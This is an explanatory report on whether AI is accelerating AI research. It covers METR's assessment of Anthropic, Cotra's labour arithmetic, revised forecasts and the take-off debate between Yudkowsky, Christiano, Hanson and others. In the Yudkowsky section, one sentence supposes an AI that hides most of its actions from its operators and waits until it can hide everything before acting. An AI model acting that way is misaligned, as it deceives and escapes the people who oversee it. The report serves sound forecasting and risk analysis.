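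The safety argument is reasonable, since a description of what sped up research at Anthropic would help anyone trying to do the same elsewhere. But withholding the details leaves forecasters without the evidence they need most, which is METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and for thinking that no bottleneck is close. Whether the acceleration will continue depends on whether those two judgements are right. Forecasters can see how fast the index has grown, but they can't test the unreleased models behind the latest scores.

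Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. It also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it some incentive to be gentle. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

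### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies a far larger increase in what each researcher gets done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Her argument starts from effective compute, where doublings from training compute and doublings from better algorithms add up. Suppose each contributes one doubling a year:

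1 (training compute) + 1 (algorithms) = 2

Overall progress then doubles, but training compute grows no faster than before:

1 (training compute) + 3 (algorithms) = 4

If training compute and algorithms had been contributing equally, algorithmic progress would have to triple for total progress to double. If compute had been contributing only half as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows the exact size of the speed-up or AI's share of it.

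Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra uses the equal-weights Cobb-Douglas model, in which research output rises with the square root of labour. Multiplying output by 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

That would be enough only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months at that pace, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

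The feedback equation shows how sensitive this last step is. This example keeps Cotra's equal weights and sets β to 1, so ideas get harder to find in proportion to software quality. Software efficiency used to triple each year and now grows 2.5 times as fast, which at first takes about 6 times the labour. After three months, software is about 1.5 times as good as it would have been at the old pace. Ideas are harder to find by the same factor, so the labour needed rises to 14 times the old amount, and after six months to 32 times. On these assumptions, an uplift of 10 could not have sustained the faster pace for even three months. Cotra's figure can be right only if AI became the main cause very recently, or if ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than assumed here.

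Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against imagining it as a team of ten for every researcher, because ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

The result also depends on which figure in METR's range is right. The table applies METR's 80% to the growth above the old rate, then follows Cotra's steps without the allowance for harder ideas. It assumes that training compute had been contributing 50% to 100% as much as algorithms.

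| Overall pace compared with the old rate | Pace with only AI's share of the speed-up | Necessary speed-up in algorithmic progress | Necessary increase in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.4–1.5 | About 2-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.1–2.4 | 4- to 6-fold |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4–4.2 | 12- to 18-fold |

AI would only need to double the effective labour to produce the speed-up at the bottom of METR's range, but would need to increase it at least twelvefold to produce the speed-up at the top. The uncertainty is much larger for labour than for progress because the calculation squares the speed-up.

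Cotra's choice of the Cobb-Douglas model matters as much as the starting figure. In the earlier CES example, where chips and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, even infinite labour could only double research output. In that case, algorithms could not improve 2.5 times as fast unless something else had also changed, such as the supply of chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is separate from the supply of chips for experiments. If AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, a shortage of chips limits research less severely than in the pessimistic models.

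### What the staff's own estimates are worth

Anthropic's employees give a figure close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of its reasons, which are that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who writes code ten times as fast may leave colleagues with ten times as much to review. An average can also hide large differences between people. *wunan's shortform* discusses an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users in which the median uplift was 2 but the mean was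 above 3, so some people must have given much higher answers than the rest. wunan doubts even those figures, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Anthropic's surveys have had other problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one that the company had used to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR criticised the small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

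Kwa (2026) tried to estimate uplift from the amount of code that staff produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is still worth as much as it was then, all the standard economic models Kwa tried give an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about the value of a line is hard to check, because AI might write more lines to do the same job.

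Cotra notes that the staff's 12 agrees surprisingly well with her 10. The agreement only weakly supports her estimate, because her figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more and the staff may be exaggerating. But her argument doesn't depend on the staff being right. If they had overestimated their uplift by a factor of two, the true figure of 6 would still be enough for the middle row of the table, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

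### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple calculation from METR's figures gives nearly the same result:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This was unlikely under their August model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The speed-up is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group thought events overall were moving more slowly than in the scenario.

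Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of the group's forecasters expect it during 2027, and each gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which would outdo top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The change is especially large for Lifland, whose August median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than SAR, was January 2030. The group says METR's report was the biggest of many influences on its members.

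It used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | What it extrapolates | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertain inputs |
| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
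| Uplift per index point, using staff reports | The growing gain in uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | December 2027 |
| Uplift per index point, assuming no meaningful automation a year earlier | The same | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Self-improvement through software alone, assuming that it can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | The full model, including further automation | February 2027 |

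The research-taste method tells us the most about what METR's finding changes. It predicts SAR in 2027 even if AI doesn't accelerate research any more than it already does. A forecaster who doubts that the acceleration will compound could therefore accept that date, but only if they also accept that the recent pace will last and that the group has correctly estimated how good AI's research judgement already is.

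The earliest date, February 2027, deserves less weight. To get it, the group ran its existing model many times and discarded every run that did not reproduce the speed-up METR reported. Few runs did, and they tended to be ones in which AI's research taste was already about as good as a median human researcher's by September 2026. Keeping only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave a later date, because these runs had slower growth than most of those that matched the November figure alone. The larger problem is that the model gave the observed speed-up a very low probability. If the model's structure is wrong, selecting its most extreme runs won't correct it. Lifland and colleagues examined possible explanations for the failure but could not reach strong conclusions.

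The agreement between the methods is also less impressive than it looks, because they share much of their evidence. Several use METR's estimate of the speed-up, and others use the staff's reports or Anthropic's own ratings of how automated its research is. An error in the company's data could therefore move several of the dates in the same direction. The group thinks the staff's reports may be too optimistic, but that assuming exponential growth in uplift may be too cautious.

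Cotra goes further than these dates for SAR, arguing that if AI's help to researchers keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. But METR's finding doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. That still depends on whether each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce the next one.

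Cunningham and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of how close that is. With r at 1, research effort must grow by 15% for each point on the capabilities index, or double every five points. The staff's reported uplift doubled in a few months. If Anthropic's models have been gaining 30 points a year, twice the usual pace, five points would take two months, so the reported doubling was probably somewhat too slow. With Ho and Whitfill's higher estimate of r, research effort would need to double every nine points, or in about three and a half months, and the company might already meet the condition. The published data are too imprecise to show which conclusion is right.

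Zvi Mowshowitz was not surprised by the finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published on thezvi, he made only minor changes to his views because he had already made the major ones. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) He thought the finding fitted what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for some time, and he found it odd that so many people were surprised, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Mowshowitz thinks people who now change their views substantially are probably right to, but must have misjudged the earlier evidence.

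### Signs of acceleration in public data

The case for acceleration is weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate didn't otherwise change. That would fit a one-off improvement better than a feedback loop. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this interpretation. Anthropic's estimates have risen with newer models. In September 2026 the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document released with the model, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models.

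The first two estimates are below 2, so until November Anthropic's published figures showed a substantial acceleration but no clear doubling. METR's higher figure depends partly on a few models that only Anthropic and people it invites can test. Outsiders will be able to check some of this if Anthropic releases those models or equally capable ones. If the models are as good as their scores suggest, public indices should soon rise faster than before.

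A benchmark index may also overstate how much more useful the models have become. AECI mostly covers tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work. The index's tests are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to normal could look like an acceleration. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

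Revenue gives outsiders evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This faster growth could come entirely from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the total would grow faster over time even if both companies grew at constant rates. The figures would show a real acceleration only if Anthropic kept growing roughly tenfold a year once it accounted for most of the revenue. Even then, they would show that AI had become more valuable to customers, not that it was speeding up research.

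METR has also kept testing publicly available models. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills were getting harder to measure. But the tests don't measure how fast a company develops its next models, which METR could study only from inside the company.

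AI has sped up its own development at just one company, Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, but that goal doesn't show how much AI speeds up its work now. If Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from using AI, other developers with similar models should show a similar acceleration. Assessing a second company would test this directly.

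### Did insiders have better evidence?

Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account in August than it gave METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It reviewed both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

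The difference between just under 2 and 2 matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of that research must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company already has. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

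Cotra's reading is plausible, but METR's figures don't confirm it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below 2. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR compared recent progress with a period that it thinks may have been unusually slow. With a faster baseline, the same progress would fall short of a doubling. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's report, including where the company stands in relation to the policy.

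Private evidence changed some minds. METR's team initially expected no large acceleration because of diminishing returns and the need for more computing power. After eleven weeks with the data, most of the staff on the project thought progress had doubled. Outside forecasters who relied on Anthropic's August statement would have had good reason to expect a smaller acceleration. Some of the AI Futures Project's surprise in November therefore came from what Anthropic had left out.

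But secrecy doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The September system card had already publicly put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and Mowshowitz reached a gloomy forecast without seeing the redacted data. He had treated warnings from company insiders as evidence about what they had seen, while others discounted those warnings. METR's team members saw the same confidential material but still disagreed with one another about how to interpret it.

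## Why do some expect a sudden jump and others decades of gradual change?

Forecasters who accept all of METR's figures for Anthropic could still expect anything from decades of ordinary economic growth to a single AI system overpowering humanity within days of crossing some threshold. Nobody has data on superhuman AI, so they have to argue from past cases, and they choose different ones. Some start from human evolution, others from the history of inventions or of economic growth.

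### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main example of a jump is the human species. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection added fairly few genes on the way from apes to people. It favoured brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and those same brains later proved able to build nuclear power plants. In his 2021 online debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky concluded that small changes to the design of a mind can sometimes hugely increase its general ability. AI developers could come across such a change too.

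Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering, and an ability that isn't being selected for can change abruptly. Developers, in contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have done so much earlier.

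The reply rests on Christiano's more general claim, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), that it is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody does the worse version first. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much to train a less capable AI that could still transform the world, and profited from it in the meantime.

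Yudkowsky answers that an invention can contain 95% of the ideas behind a later one and have almost none of its effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend of progress in computer Go. Effects can also jump while abilities improve gradually. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything, and then to act.

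These examples show that jumps happen, but Yudkowsky picked them because they were jumps. AI Impacts searched more widely and found ten large, well-supported jumps among 38 technological trends. This isn't a fair estimate of how common jumps are either, because the group looked for trends that were likely to contain one. Some of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but the record time for crossing the Atlantic fell suddenly once they had the range to fly it nonstop. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that no argument has convinced it to expect a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare.

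Christiano's point about selection considerably weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. AI's development since their debate also fits his view better, because companies have sold each generation of models before building a stronger one. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose claim is about an AI that nobody has built yet.

His best argument for a threshold comes from nuclear physics. In a reactor, each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. The chain reaction dies out if k is 0.999 but grows until something stops it if k is 1.001, so a tiny improvement to the reactor can completely change its output. The feedback condition for an intelligence explosion, r above 1, is a similar threshold.

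However, growth just past a threshold can be slow. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons grows by 0.1% per generation and takes 693 generations to double. This seems sudden only because each generation lasts a fraction of a second, whereas a generation of AI models takes months. Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI that can improve itself much faster than that, and the threshold argument doesn't show that one will exist.

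### How fast is a "slow" take-off?

Christiano's 2018 post also proposed a test. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years have to end before the single year begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling would pass as the last part of a four-year one. A doubling time converts into a growth rate like this:

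annual growth = 2^(1 ÷ doubling time in years) − 1

| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 19 years (2000 to 2019) | 3.7% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The first row uses a figure from Open Philanthropy, which puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion, twice its level in 2000. Even in a "slow" take-off, the economy would have to grow five times as fast as it did over that period for four years, and then much faster. Suppose that growth starts at 4% and the rate doubles every year, to 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% and 128%. This counts as slow because output multiplies by 2.7 in the four years before the first year of more than 100% growth. If the rate triples every year instead, it goes from 4% to 108% in three years, and the take-off doesn't count as slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the words differently. According to AI Impacts,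 he called a take-off slow if it lasted decades or centuries and moderate if it lasted months or years, so Christiano's slow take-off would be a moderate one for Bostrom.

AI could also improve smoothly and still fail the test. A reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people:

world output = human output + AI output

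If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4, counting human output as 1. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from close to zero and the total doubled from about 1 to 2, so take-off counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 12.5% to 125% of human output. World output would have grown by only about 30% over the previous four years, even including ordinary human growth, so take-off counts as fast.

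In this model, the result depends on whether AI output grows more or less than about threefold a year. Frontier AI companies' revenue has recently been growing faster than that, as Todd's figures showed. But AI is still a tiny part of the world economy, and industries usually grow more slowly as they get larger.

Short timelines also make it hard to meet the test for a slow take-off. If output first doubled within a single year in 2031, a slow take-off would require a four-year doubling that began by the start of 2027. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and a transformed economy soon afterwards is therefore predicting a fast take-off by Christiano's definition, even if AI capability improves smoothly.

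Yudkowsky doesn't expect economic statistics to give warning of the change. He expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, because he thinks regulation and bureaucracy will keep weaker AI systems from transforming the economy. In his view, Christiano's test assumes that those systems can get past these barriers.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson prefers to compare AI with earlier changes in the growth of the whole economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a model to estimates of world output going back two million years. In the version he preferred, history consists of a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each with growth more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier period.

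| What grew | Doubling time | When it came to dominate | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | About 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The last doubling time, 6.3 years, is much shorter than the roughly 15 years the world economy took to double when Hanson wrote, because his model treats the change from farming to industry as unfinished. If the next mode speeds up growth by a factor similar to the earlier ones, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) gave a range of a week to a month. It started from a doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold, which actually give three weeks to three months. Its range fits the 6.3-year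 figure better.

This method is much worse at predicting when the change will come. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as animal brains, the change would come around 2075. With only three or four cases, the forecast depends on which one Hanson uses. He states the assumptions in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, where he expects the next transition within roughly a century if the pattern holds.

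Other economists fit a different curve to much the same history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the next 600, followed by 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. In Hanson's paper, the best-fitting curve with ever-shorter doublings reached a mathematical singularity in 2004. Growth had already stopped accelerating by then. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown is the better guide to future growth. Someone who thinks a growing population drove the acceleration has a reason to expect it to resume, since AI could take the place of extra people.

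Hanson's explanation for the next jump is also about labour. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a technology that improves only one sector can't change overall growth much. He pictures human tasks as land and machine ability as a rising sea. For centuries the water has covered one task at a time, which made the remaining human tasks more valuable. But if many tasks lie at about the same height, a small further rise would flood them all at once. Economic growth could then jump even though machines had improved smoothly. Companies could make machine workers faster than people can raise and train children, and those workers would get cheaper as computing did.

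In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these ideas on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world by building an AI that improved itself. Hanson thought innovation consists mostly of many small gains by the people who build and use things. He argued that each gain matters less in a system with more parts, so the world economy should improve most smoothly. He did expect a sudden change in growth, but across the economy rather than in one machine in one laboratory.

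That makes Hanson an odd example of someone who expects gradual change. He calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Such a transition would come close to failing Christiano's test for a slow take-off, and one as abrupt as the transition to farming would certainly fail it.

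Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's predictions about how AI would develop have held up completely. Hanson thought scanning and simulating human brains offered the best chance of human-level AI within a century, but developers have made rapid progress without doing so. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that reality had gone even further in his direction than he had expected. But the leading systems come from large companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power, which looks more like the accumulated investment Hanson expected than a breakthrough by one small project.

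### Signs of a singularity in economic data

Hanson used millennia of growth to argue that a jump is possible. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, looked at recent decades to see whether one had begun. He set the threshold at growth above 20% a year, only slightly faster than Christiano's four-year doubling.

In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how well information can replace "stuff" such as labour, energy and natural resources. Computing has improved enormously, for example, but it can't replace food. If information is a poor substitute for everything else, the slow-growing part of the economy eventually takes up almost all spending and limits overall growth. If it is a good substitute, the fast-growing part comes to dominate the economy, and overall growth speeds up. Suppose information capital contributes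 growth of 25% a year and everything else 2%. The economy grows at about 3% when information accounts for 5% of it, and at about 20% when information accounts for 80%. Growth can therefore accelerate even if technology improves at a constant rate. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation of Nordhaus's in which this happens.

Nordhaus derived seven signs of an approaching singularity and checked them against American data.

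| Expected sign | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on industries with fast productivity growth | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Yes, but at the recent rate it reaches 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, compared with wages | No; the fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 |
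| The stock of capital grows faster than output | No; it grew slightly more slowly |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Its share is rising, but it needs more than a century |
| Wage growth speeds up | No; in private business it fell from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% in 2000–2013 |

The results are good evidence that computers and the internet had not set off explosive growth by the early 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about AI, since the data end before the first large language models. If Hanson's plateau exists, most of these signs would not appear until shortly before machines reached it. Extrapolating capital's share over a century assumes that no such plateau is coming, which is the point in dispute. One commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted that purely economic evidence would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below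 50%, but still saw a meaningful probability of one coming soon and thought Nordhaus had relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for decades of gradual change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may improve quickly, but argue that it will transform the economy slowly because people and institutions take a long time to adopt any technology. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan gives the timescale as "over decades".

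They divide the process into three stages, which a review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Training a better language model is invention, building a useful research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. They think most of the progress in generative AI so far has been invention, and that wide diffusion is still a long way off. Factories similarly took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods planned around steam engines.

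Speeding up the first stage does little to shorten the others. If a medicine takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of trials, approval and setting up production, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to eight years. Development would be only 1.25 times as fast. An AI a thousand times more intelligent would save no more time unless it also shortened the trials or persuaded regulators to accept fewer of them. For this reason, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the thesis even to AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI brings most of its benefits and risks when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI system itself.

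Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. He pointed out in 2021 that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He also argued that perfect machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade, and that laws preventing people from building houses would also stop robots. He and the normal-technology camp both expect the economy to change little while AI is weaker than people. After that, Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to bypass institutions, while Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can keep control of what AI is allowed to do.

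Their forecast therefore depends partly on external limits on AI's power staying in place. The guide says that many limits are external "and should be", which is a recommendation as well as a prediction. If competition leads companies or governments to remove them, AI could spread faster than earlier technologies did. Christiano responds to the adoption argument that today's AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast, and there will be systems in between. That seems reasonable for office work, because an AI that can do a whole job needs less reorganisation around it than a tool that does a tenth of one. It is less convincing for medicines and power stations, where trials and construction cause the delays.

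Even if its effects start gradually, AI may not stay comparable to earlier technologies. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes this objection and argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from slow adoption. Electricity spread slowly, but it never did the work of the engineers who installed it. If AI learns to do the work of the engineers who deploy it, the history of electrification will be a poor guide to how long the later stages take.

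### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They compare this to going through all the advances from the 1920s to the 2020s, including nuclear weapons, with a tenth of the time to respond. They worry that some decisions made in such a period would be very hard to reverse.

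Some expect a sudden jump because they think the amount of thinking devoted to research could grow very quickly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI's contribution to research could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade, even if AI improved at only half its recent rate. That is about fourfold growth a year.

Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require roughly 500 times today's research effort by the end, if effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep progress at a constant pace because ideas get harder to find. At that rate, effort would grow about 50-fold over a century, and making the same progress ten times as fast would require ten times that effort. If researchers duplicated one another's work so much that progress rose only with the square root of effort, it would require about 5,000 times today's effort.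 A millionfold increase would be more than enough in either case.

But research requires laboratories, clinical trials and prototypes as well as thinking. If these limit progress as severely as chips did in the pessimistic CES example, a decade would bring at most twenty years of progress instead of a hundred. MacAskill and Moorhouse could therefore be right about the number of automated researchers but wrong about a century of progress in a decade. Their argument is strongest for mathematics and software and weakest for medicine, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients.

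Software could therefore improve much faster than the physical economy grows. AI can improve software on existing chips, but factories, power stations and robots take time to build. For some months or years, AI might outdo every human researcher while economic output still grew at 3 or 4% a year. How long this lasted would depend on how much a superhuman AI could achieve with existing workers and machines. The period might be short if AI could direct them far better than human managers do, but it could last a decade or more if every important step needed new factories and official approval. In that case, the world outside the AI companies would look much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

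### Observations that would separate the views

Yudkowsky and the normal-technology camp both expect economic growth to continue at 3 or 4% for now, so seeing that growth would by itself be little evidence for either view. They disagree more clearly about what happens once AI can do research without people.

| View | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's sudden jump | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers, and several years of steady, moderate gains follow |
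| Christiano's slow take-off | AI far beyond human experts arrives while world output is still growing at 3–4% a year |
| Hanson's economy-wide change | One developer's AI pulls far ahead of all the others and stays there |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology | Medicine, manufacturing and construction speed up several-fold within a few years of automated research |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century | AI does nearly all research, but physical technology improves hardly any faster than before |

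If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, some of these observations could come before 2030. Forecasters could first see whether AI capability surges within months of that milestone, since software has the fewest physical delays. Physical technology would take longer to judge. Forecasters could measure the time from a new drug's discovery to its approval, or from a chip factory's design to its first chips, to see whether AI was shortening these slow stages or only the thinking that comes before them.

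The most useful early figure for Christiano's test is how fast AI's output is growing once it makes up several per cent of the world economy. If it is still growing tenfold a year, the world economy could double in one year without first having doubled over four years. If its growth has slowed to twofold a year, there would be time for a four-year doubling first, even if AI eventually did all the work.

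## What do different groups of forecasters predict, and how accurate have they been?

Most of those observations are still to come, so people who want a date now often turn to surveys. Median forecasts for something like human-level AI range from 2028 to 2098, depending on the group and the question. A single survey of AI researchers accounts for most of that range. Their median was 2042 when AI Impacts asked about tasks and 2098 when it asked about occupations.

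AI Impacts ran that survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed both experts and superforecasters, first in its 2022 tournament, whose AI dates Hadshar reports. It now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates for AGI. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Laboratory leaders seldom attach a probability to a date, but Cunningham and colleagues cite one who did, Anthropic's Jack Clark.

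| Group | Milestone | Date of survey | Sample | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | 2042 |
| AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | December 2024 | As above | 2098 |
| Tournament experts | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning | June–October 2022 | 23–24, including 9 AI experts | 2046 |
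| Tournament superforecasters | As above | June–October 2022 | 32–34 | 2060 |
| Panel experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | At least 264, together with the superforecasters | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | As above | April–May 2026 | As above | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | July 2026 | About 1,800 | August 2028 |
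| Metaculus users | General AI, more strictly defined | July 2026 | About 1,900 | October 2032 |
| Jack Clark | AI could build its own successor without help | May 2026 | 1 | Before the end of 2028 (60% by then) |

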